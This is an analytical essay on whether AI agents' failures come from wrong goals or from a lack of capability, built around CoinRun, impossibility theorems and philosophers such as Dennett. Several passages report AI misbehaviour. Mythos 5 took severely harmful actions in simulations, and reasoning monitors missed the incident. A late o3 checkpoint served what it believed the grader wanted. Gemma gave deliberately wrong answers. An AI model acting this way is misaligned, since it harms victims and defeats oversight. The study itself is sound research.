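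**A conditional goal.** Suppose an agent runs past lone coins but makes a detour for any coin beside a wall. Strict invariance rules out the goal "go right" after the first detour, but parsimony may still favor it. To use invented numbers, suppose "go right" takes 5 bits to describe and "get coins beside walls, otherwise go right" takes 13. If the simpler goal gives each detour a probability of 1/8, as a random slip, each detour adds 3 bits to the simpler explanation. Its total is 11 bits after two detours, still below 13, but 14 bits after three. This conflict is mild because more data will end it.

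Mythos 5 seemed indifferent to real victims when investigators added signs that its target was real, but responsive when they stated outright that it was. A single goal could explain both results. Suppose the model goes ahead whenever the probability that the target is real, multiplied by the harm it would then do, is less than the value of finishing the task. If the added signs left that probability at 5%, going ahead implies that the model weighs the harm at less than 20 times the value of the task, and stopping when it was certain implies that it weighs the harm at more than the value of the task. Its concern for victims could therefore be anywhere from slight to considerable. This account is simplified, since the model went ahead in only some of the continuations and its belief may have been biased.

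### More environments reveal more of the same policy

Combining the criteria does not overcome the impossibility results, at least when the interventions change only what the agent observes. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, and moving the coin or opening up the wall reveals only part of that policy.

The same is true of many belief tests on language models. A model with fixed weights turns text into a response, so a new prompt or an edited transcript is another input to the same policy. But finetuning on invented documents changes the weights.

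Environmental tests are still useful, since nobody knows the whole policy of a real system. They can also make it unnecessary to decide between a wrong goal and a lack of capability. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work showing that some predictions about new circumstances hold even when the data only partly determine people's preferences and beliefs. Similarly, an observer who only wants to predict the CoinRun agent can make some predictions without deciding why it failed. A developer who wants to repair the agent still has to choose a description, because two networks with the same policy may respond differently to the same repair.

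### What changing the network adds

Suppose an end-seeker and a coin-seeker with a permanent blind spot behave identically in every possible level, so that rearranging the level cannot distinguish them. An experimenter could instead place a lone coin on a ledge and copy into each network the activity that a recognised coin would produce there. The coin-seeker should then make the detour, while the end-seeker should run past.

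Armstrong and Mindermann use two short programs to illustrate the value of looking inside an agent. The agent is Alice, the poker player who may want to win Bob's money or to flatter him by losing. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. In the paper's example hand, Alice calls under both programs, but her goal seems plain from the code.

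An experimenter could also set the estimate to 0.9 in both programs. The money-seeking Alice would call, while the flattering Alice would fold. But inferring their goals from these results assumes that the number represents Alice's chance of winning. If it represented her chance of losing, the same results would imply the opposite goals.

The impossibility argument also applies to behaviour after internal edits. If π*(s, e) is what the agent does in situation s after internal edit e, then π* is a larger policy that covers edits as well as situations. A planner that ignores its reward function and produces π* would fit every result.

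Armstrong and Mindermann enlarge a policy in this way when they discuss manipulation. They add a yes-or-no variable to each situation, recording whether an AI system has taken over a person's choices, perhaps by something as drastic as brain surgery. Three descriptions then fit everything the person does:

- The person is rational throughout, and the takeover gave them a new goal.
- The person has the same goal throughout, and the takeover forced them to act against it.
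- The takeover destroyed the person's rationality but happened to leave them doing exactly what a new goal would require.

The person's behaviour fits all three descriptions, but most people would choose the second because of what they know about brain surgery and coercion.

An internal intervention therefore helps only if the experimenter has separate evidence that it changed only one part of the agent. For the copied coin signal, researchers could check whether the same activity appears for coins of different sizes and against different backgrounds. They could also copy in the activity that a crate produces. If the agent makes the same detour, the original experiment probably disturbed its steering rather than revealing an interest in coins.

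Changing the reward used in training adds a different kind of evidence. If a training method p produces different policies, p(R₁) and p(R₂), from two reward functions, it can't be a planner that ignores its reward function. But the results are still compatible with reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward, because (−p)(−R) = p(R) for any reward function R. They are also evidence about the training method, and a particular network it produced may have learned some other goal.

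A more direct experiment would retrain only the part of the network that detects coins. Researchers could train its early layers to label coins anywhere in a level, give no reward for collecting them, and freeze the layers that choose the moves. If the agent then began to collect displaced coins, poor recognition would be the best explanation of the original failure.

If the agent still ran past the coins, the result would be harder to interpret. The later layers might give coins no weight, or they might be unable to use the new signal. The early layers might also contain part of what makes the agent seek one thing over another, in which case retraining them would change its goal as well. A developer would still learn whether this repair works, which is often why developers want to classify the failure.

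Internal interventions can separate descriptions of an agent that no environment could separate, but they still require assumptions. They replace a broad assumption about how rational the agent is with a narrower one about what a particular signal does, which researchers can test in more ways.

### When agreement is strong evidence

The table compares the criteria on the main cases. Some parsimony entries are judgements, because nobody has calculated a description length for most of these systems.

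| Case | Intervention | Invariance | Parsimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock blocking a pipe | No goal, since it does not adapt to a wider pipe | "Stop the water" fails in the wider pipe | "Stays where it is" is at least as short as a goal |
| Scripted policy that walks to the goal's old position | No goal of its own, since it does not adapt | "Reach the old position" fits before and after the move | A goal is far better than a reactive rule, but a false belief could replace the wrong goal |
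| CoinRun actor | Wants to go right more plausibly than to reach the wall | "Go right" fits, and so does wanting coins with a permanent blind spot | Depends on the language |
| CoinRun critic | Values the wall, or expects a coin there | Both readings fit the levels tested | Depends on the language |
| Imagined agent that collects coins only beside walls | Makes the detour only when wall and coin are together | A conditional goal fits, and so does a blind spot | "Go right" at first, then a longer description |
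| Mythos 5 | Indifferent under moderate evidence, responsive under decisive evidence | Some concern for victims could fit both | No clear verdict |
| Sphere-visiting agent with its view upside down | Competent again once its view is the right way up | The intended goal fits both settings if the flip confuses its perception | One fault in perception is shorter than a goal of getting stuck |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Follows what it believes the grader rewards | Serving the grader fits both coding style and promise-keeping | One short goal replaces several separate habits |

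The criteria agree most clearly in two cases. The upside-down agent failed through lack of capability, and the late o3 checkpoint, at least on the tasks tested, responded to what it believed the grader wanted.

Agreement between the tests is weaker evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose three tests on CoinRun all favour the end-seeker. An end-seeker would certainly produce all three results, while a coin-seeker that recognises displaced coins would produce each one independently with probability 0.1. Together, the results would favour the end-seeker by 1,000 to 1.

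Now allow a 20% chance that a coin-seeker would have a permanent blind spot, in which case it would give all three results for certain. The probability that a coin-seeker gives them is then

0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201,

and the odds in favour of the end-seeker are only about 5 to 1. A hundred more tests of the same kind could not raise them above that, because every test takes it for granted that a coin-seeker would recognise the coin.

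Before attributing their maze agents' failures to a wrong goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed that the agents performed well on levels where the intended and proxy goals agree, and that they scored well on the proxy goal where the two conflict. These sensible checks make a general loss of skill unlikely. But an agent that wanted the cheese and recognised it only on a dish would pass both, so they don't rule out a narrower lack of capability.

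A definition can also introduce the same assumption. Friedl and colleagues argue that an agent that performs well under every condition almost certainly has an accurate model of the world. In their proof about goal misgeneralization, however, the agent performs well at the wrong objective. An agent that seeks the coin and always expects it at the end performs perfectly at reaching the end. An observer who took reaching the end as its objective would credit it with accurate beliefs, and this apparent accuracy would seem to confirm that its goal was wrong.

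Test environments can also share a feature that affects the result. Anthropic built a simulation of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was a simulation, which this time was true. Running more simulations would not show what they would do to a system they believed was real, so Anthropic is cautious about the results.

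Two judgments may also agree because one was copied from the other. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors, which look for dangerous behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitors to classify the environment as a simulation. Because their classification depended on that reasoning, their agreement with the model was not evidence that the environment was a simulation.

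Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they go wrong in different ways. One interpretability tool that Anthropic uses describes a network's internal activity in a paragraph, which may contain made-up details. Another scores individual words by how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before them, so its output can't contain made-up details, but it consists only of those scores. Anthropic treats it as meaningful evidence when both tools point to the same concept. Agreement between a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions is weaker evidence, because both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly.

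For CoinRun, the most useful additional test would avoid relying on the agent to recognise a displaced coin, for example by copying into its network the activity that a recognised coin produces. If the agent still ran past the coin, and a coin-seeker of either sort would do that only one time in ten, the odds favouring an end-seeker would rise from about 5 to 1 to about 50 to 1. This assumes that the copied activity made the network register a coin.

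## Whether the verdict depends on the observer

The odds in favour of an end-seeker depend on what an observer assumes about coin-seekers, such as how often they have a permanent blind spot. Two careful observers with different assumptions could classify the same failure differently, so the verdict can depend partly on the observer.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that an observer can decide whether a system is an agent only relative to a "reference frame", a set of prior commitments. These commitments specify where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use in working out what causes its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, one could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°. To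 rule out that goal, the observer needs a further principle about which goals are meaningful.

Deciding whether a system failed through a wrong goal or a lack of capability requires similar choices. Intervention, invariance and parsimony leave four of them open: which language to use for measuring simplicity, what range of tests to include, where to draw the system's boundary, and what standard to set for success and capability.

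### Four open choices

Changing only the language can reverse the verdict on the CoinRun agent. The prior odds were 16 to 1 for the end-seeker in one of the two invented languages described earlier, and 2 to 1 for the coin-seeker in the other.

The verdict also depends on the range of tests, since the tests with displaced coins and a permeable wall each changed which goals seemed plausible. It depends, too, on which goals someone thinks to compare. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that an observer can always describe a goal in more detail. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin, and only a test that varies the margin can distinguish these goals.

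The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is a choice because we can plausibly draw it in several places. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing. They also cite Jiang, who noted that the boundary of a neural-network agent could enclose all its layers or only the last few. Suppose the CoinRun network's early layers fail to detect a displaced coin. The agent has poor perception if the boundary encloses the whole network, but if it encloses only the last few layers, the agent works properly and receives bad information from its surroundings.

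The same problem arises with the network's actor and critic. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that neither part of an actor-critic system maximises the true reward, although the whole system seems to pursue it.

| What the observer classifies | What it did | Natural verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Ran right, past the coin and through the permeable wall | Wrong goal, unless it has a blind spot for coins |
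| Critic, as a predictor of reward | Predicted high reward at the end of the level even with no coin there | Lack of capability |
| Critic, as a record of what the network values | Gave the end of the level a high value | Wrong goal |
| Training process | Rewarded only coins | Right goal, too little variety in the levels |

Whether a system succeeds depends on what its designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues called their maze agent's choice of a yellow gem over a red line goal misgeneralization on the condition that the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". Similarly, a designer who had put the coin in CoinRun only to mark the finish would consider an agent that ran to the end successful.

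"Capable" also needs a standard, because the "quickly tuned" test requires a limit on tuning time. Suppose tuning the CoinRun agent took 5% as long as training a new one. The agent would count as capable under a 10% limit but incapable under a 1% limit.

Rajcic and Søgaard describe another approach, in which Everitt and colleagues first measure what a system can do in controlled settings and then measure how fully it uses those abilities to pursue a goal. For CoinRun, the result would depend on which controlled setting the experimenter chose. If the experimenter tested coin recognition only beside the end wall, the agent would get credit for an ability it might lack elsewhere.

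### The argument for relativity

One can put the argument that the verdict is relative to the observer as follows:

1. The verdict on a failure changes with at least one of these choices.
2. Nothing about the system fixes that choice.
3. So the verdict is partly the observer's.

Premise 1 is true of the CoinRun agent but not of every failure. One exception is the sphere-visiting agent that got stuck when researchers turned its view upside down. If we drew the agent's boundary to exclude its camera, the fault would lie in the camera, but the agent would still not have a wrong goal. A little tuning might teach the agent to cope, and it would then count as capable. But goal misgeneralization also requires some other goal that fits the behaviour, and getting stuck near the top of the map would count as a goal only in a very odd language.

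Even when an observer's choice changes the verdict, the two verdicts may be compatible. A passenger can be still relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and neither is a matter of opinion. Similarly, "the actor runs right" and "the training process pursues coins" can both be true because they describe different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply about the choice of boundary and answer that their other three commitments are also relative. But a similar reply works for the range of tests, as long as each observer states which environments a verdict covers.

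The language is a harder case because two observers who agree on the boundary, the tests and the standard can still disagree about whether this actor wants coins.

Premise 2 therefore matters most for the language. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument mainly shows that several frames are possible, and one of them could still be better than the others. They suggest that observers might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain, but say it is unclear which such principles are defensible. They have not yet formally defined a frame or proved their claim.

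There may also be a fact that an observer cannot discover. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who walked to places such as their favourite spots in a town with 24 destinations. The program stored each pedestrian's preferences separately from the pedestrian's beliefs about which places were open. Every place was open, so a pedestrian who avoided one because it seemed closed was acting on a false belief.

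Someone who saw a simulated pedestrian take only one walk might have been unable to tell whether it had a false belief or disliked the place. Doering and colleagues point out that many combinations of beliefs and desires fit any finite record of behaviour. But which combination caused the walk was a fact about the program, however an observer described it. Doering and colleagues trained a neural network to infer beliefs and desires from the pedestrians' movements, but they had to give it the correct ones during training, and they do not claim that behaviour alone would have revealed them.

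The CoinRun network has no separate store of beliefs, but it could still be a fact that the network would collect displaced coins if its coin detection worked everywhere. That fact would not depend on anyone's choice of language either. So premise 2 does not follow just because behaviour doesn't settle the matter.

Premise 2 is true of the standard for the intended task, since nothing in the network records what its designers meant. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the designers' intentions determine what the intended task is, and an observer can ask the designers. Premise 2 is also true of the threshold for "capable", and there the conclusion does follow for borderline cases. An agent that needs 5% of the original training is capable only by convention, much as a person of borderline height is tall only by convention.

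### Stances and real patterns

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any goal fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. Armstrong thinks that dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward is a stance the observer takes for some purpose, not a natural fact about the world. His own purpose is to work out people's preferences so that an AI system can satisfy them.

Armstrong grants that an observer could exclude the three degenerate pairs with two bits of information. But other pairs, almost as strange, would still fit, and an observer who excluded them all would more or less have supplied the right answer themselves.

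This view is plausible for people and trained networks, which nobody built in two parts, but less so for the simulated pedestrians, whose programmers built them that way.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also thinks that we ascribe beliefs and desires by taking a stance, but he argues that the patterns we see from that stance can be real. His example in *Real Patterns* (1991) is a picture of ten rows of ninety dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with some dots changed at random. He counts the pattern as real if some description of the picture is shorter than a list of all the dots, whether or not anyone has found that description.

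Listing the dots takes 900 bits. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, an efficient code can record the errors in about 73 bits, plus a few to state the pattern. If one in four is wrong, the errors take about 730 bits, which is still a saving if the pattern can be stated briefly. If half the dots are wrong, recording the errors takes as many bits as listing the dots, so the pattern no longer saves anything.

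By this test, the goal of going right is a real pattern in the CoinRun agent's behaviour, because it describes that behaviour more briefly than a list of moves would. But the goal of getting the coin, combined with a permanent blind spot, passes for the same reason.

Dennett accepts that the same data can contain two real patterns. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret Ella's beliefs differently. Both predict her behaviour well in the long run, but they sometimes disagree, even about matters of life and death, and each treats their own mistakes as noise. If neither can find a pattern in the mistakes that would improve their account, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them describes her real beliefs. The observer can then choose between the two interpretations on practical grounds.

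Dennett also mentions an earlier example that is closer to CoinRun, in which two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors. He says there is no answer to which machine it really is. Likewise, an observer who thinks the CoinRun agent seeks the end of the level and one who thinks it seeks the coin can both predict that it will run past a displaced coin, but the first would count this as a success and the second as an error.

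Even if the verdict depends on the observer, not every interpretation is acceptable. Dennett says an observer can refute an interpretation by forcing its defender to make ever more elaborate excuses. In this way, parsimony counts against interpreting an agent as a coin-seeker if the interpretation has to give it different false beliefs from level to level.

His argument is less convincing for someone who has to repair the agent. He concedes that a close look at what happened in Ella just before she acted would favour one interpretation. But he replies that using such details means no longer explaining her through beliefs and desires, and explaining her through her design or physical makeup instead. An engineer has no reason to avoid that change of explanation.

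*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a more demanding test, based on the length of the shortest program that could work out the interpretation from the physical system. This test could favour one description of the CoinRun agent if a short program could read "coin ahead" from the network's activity but only a long one could read "coin expected at the end". However, program length depends on the programming language, so the test limits the observer's choice of interpretation but doesn't eliminate it.

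### Fahrenheit and Celsius

The idea that no deeper fact decides between interpretations goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that two manuals for translating a language could fit everything its speakers do and still give different translations. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Quine compares people who grow up with the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, whose twigs and branches differ inside.

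An agent that seeks the end of the level and an agent that seeks the coin but has a permanent blind spot could behave identically while differing internally. But anyone who wants to change that behavior needs to know the internal structure that produces it.

The philosopher Donald Davidson found Quine's result much less alarming. According to Davidson, whom Dennett also quotes, two successful interpretations are like two temperature scales. The air can be at 32° Fahrenheit and 0° Celsius without contradiction, and having two scales doesn't make temperature unreal.

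The comparison works because F = 1.8C + 32 converts any reading on one scale to the other, even after someone changes the temperature. Two road crews, one using Fahrenheit and the other Celsius, would salt the same roads. Doubling all of an agent's rewards is harmless in the same way.

In the coin example, a formula converts agent A's beliefs and utilities into agent B's, much like converting between two scales. But the formula fails when an experimenter sets both agents' beliefs to the same value, because the agents then act differently. Two descriptions can therefore be interchangeable under one set of interventions but not under a larger one.

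Dennett calls Davidson's comparison flawed because rival interpretations can predict different behaviour. The CoinRun descriptions present a different difficulty, because they predict the same behaviour in every level but recommend different repairs. If a developer could retrain each part of the network separately, one description would recommend retraining only the agent's recognition of coins, and the other only how strongly it pursues them.

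| Retraining recognition alone | Retraining pursuit alone | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | The agent wanted coins but did not recognise them |
| Fails | Works | The agent recognised coins but did not want them enough |
| Fails | Fails | It had both faults, or the division does not fit the network |
| Works | Works | Either description will do |

In the first two rows, the descriptions refer to different things rather than to the same thing at two scales, since a developer who acted on the wrong one would make a repair that didn't fix the failure.

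The last row could arise if a coin's influence on the agent was the strength of its signal multiplied by the weight that the later layers gave that signal. Suppose a displaced coin produces a signal of 0.4, the weight is 0.5, and the agent makes a detour only if the product is at least 0.4. The product is 0.2, so the agent runs past the coin. Doubling either the signal or the weight would make the agent take the detour, so it may be a mistake to ask which of them really caused the failure.

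Davidson's comparison nearly works in this case because both descriptions lead to a successful repair. It isn't perfect, because doubling the weight would also make the agent pursue coins beside the wall more strongly, while improving the signal from displaced coins would not.

If developers cannot retrain recognition without affecting pursuit, there may be no fact about which of the two was defective.

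### Where the keycard is

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who studied the difficulty of testing deception detectors, apply Dennett's approach to language models. On this view, a model has a belief to the extent that ascribing it helps predict what the model does. They add that several similar sets of beliefs may predict a system's behavior equally well in the situations that matter, and that there may be no "ground truth" about which set it has.

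In one example, someone arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. Their belief could be described in many ways, such as that the keycard is on the bed, in the bedroom, or in a coat pocket, and perhaps nothing makes one of these descriptions exactly right.

This is convincing for fine details, but the card is at home under every candidate. The example does not rule out a fact about whether the person forgot the card or left it behind on purpose. Smith and colleagues say they do not deny that observers can tell beliefs apart, and suggest only that observers may be limited in how precisely they can do so.

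They think the problem is worse for language models than for animals. An observer can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. It's usually safe to assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. A language model's beliefs and desires may both be in doubt.

One of their cases divides in much the same way as CoinRun. A user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help make a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan.

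Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably trying to compromise between refusing and obeying the instruction about format, in which case it roughly succeeded. But they acknowledge that it might have wanted to deceive the user and been unable to stop itself from adding the explanation, which would be a failure of capability.

An experimenter may be able to choose between the two accounts by also allowing the model to decline. A model looking for a way to refuse should then decline, while one that wanted to mislead the user should still give the wrong letter. The accounts differ about more than a detail like the position of a keycard.

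### Goals inside the network

Realists about goals think an agent's goals are states inside it, and that finding them would settle what it wants. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) contrasts this representationalist view with two others. Dispositionalists think wanting something is a tendency to act in certain ways in actual and possible situations. Interpretationists, including Davidson and Dennett, think wanting something is behaving in a way that makes sense as the rational pursuit of it.

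Realism suits some AI systems well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents in a simulated town, each with a file of sentences recording its goals and memories. A program passes the relevant sentences to a language model, which plans what the agent will do. One agent, whose file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents. An investigator could read the sentence recording that goal, delete it and see whether the invitations stopped.

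Testers also have a practical reason to examine a system's internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with a wrong goal may behave well as long as this is useful to it. An interpretationist can accept this, since the wrong goal would still affect the system's behaviour in some possible situation, even if no tester ever creates that situation.

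The main objection to realism is that someone still has to interpret whatever is found inside the system. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, imagines finding a person's intention written in a language of the brain. That would be another text, and people could dispute its meaning too.

Dennett once umpired a baseball game and, on a close call, gave the hand signal for "out" while shouting "safe". He could not say which he had meant. He decided the shout should count because he was better at speaking than at making umpires' signals. A brain scan might not have helped, since it could have shown both intentions.

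The conflict between the CoinRun network's actor and critic raises a similar problem. Treating either one as the guide to the network's real goal requires an argument about its role. If the question is what the agent will do, the actor is the better guide, because only the actor chooses the agent's moves.

The same applies to any signal that researchers might identify as the agent's goal. They would have to show that changing the signal changes what the agent pursues (intervention), that it does so in many kinds of level (invariance), and that a simpler account, such as "this signal turns the agent to the right", does not explain the results equally well (parsimony).

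Internal evidence needs interpretation, but some interpretations are better than others. Dennett says this need is not a serious problem when the meaning of an internal representation is obvious. When a sentence about a party reliably produces invitations, its meaning is fairly obvious, and much clearer than anything yet known about the CoinRun network.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical, arguing that researchers cannot measure goal-directedness objectively and that any such measurement shows only how well a model of agents fits a system. They doubt that looking inside the system would help, because different networks may pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For instance, a mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow.

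Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

The experiment gives little support to that conclusion. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which task it had learned, so there was a fact that these classifiers missed. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of classifier could explain the failure, though they consider this less likely because two types gave the same result. They would also accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions.

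### Which choices are reasonable

An observer can rule out some combinations of language, tests, boundary and standard as unreasonable without showing that only one is correct. If every reasonable combination gives the same verdict, the verdict does not depend on which one the observer chooses.

If C contains a single combination, every verdict trivially survives. If it contains every possible language, the impossibility results make it unlikely that any verdict about goals survives. Between these extremes, evidence can make the choice of language unimportant. Suppose researchers copied the activity produced by a recognised coin into the CoinRun network and the agent still ran past, a result ten times as likely for an end-seeker as for a coin-seeker. In one invented language, prior odds of 16 to 1 for the end-seeker would become 160 to 1. In the other, prior odds of 2 to 1 for the coin-seeker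 would become 5 to 1 for the end-seeker, so the two observers would agree.

Someone could still favor the coin-seeker by choosing a language in which the end-seeker takes ten more bits to describe. The odds would then be about 1,000 to 1 for the coin-seeker before the test and 100 to 1 afterwards. Ruling out that language requires a reason that doesn't already assume the answer.

The results of repairs could help an observer choose between the two languages. Suppose developers had 100 agents that failed as the CoinRun agent did, and that retraining coin recognition alone fixed 70 of them, while retraining pursuit alone fixed the other 30. The observer can score each language by the number of bits it would take to record these results, given the odds assigned beforehand in that language. With odds of 16 to 1 in favour of end-seekers, the record would take about 289 bits. With odds of 2 to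 1 in favour of coin-seekers, it would take about 88. The second language would therefore be the better choice for the next agent of this kind, though possibly not for agents trained differently.

The purpose of the classification can restrict other choices too. For a developer planning a repair, the boundary should include the parts they can change, and the tests should cover the conditions in which the system will operate. An investigator deciding whether a training method is safe might reasonably put the whole training process inside the boundary.

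People have to agree on how much tuning a system can need and still count as capable, because no experiment can determine that limit. They can avoid some disputes by reporting how much tuning they used. For example, "The agent learned to collect displaced coins after 5% of its original training" remains true whatever limit people choose.

A developer may prefer to attribute its system's misbehaviour to a lack of capability rather than a wrong goal, and could choose tests and standards that support this after seeing the results. An outside evaluator could reduce that risk by publishing the tests, the boundary and the threshold before anyone runs the experiment.
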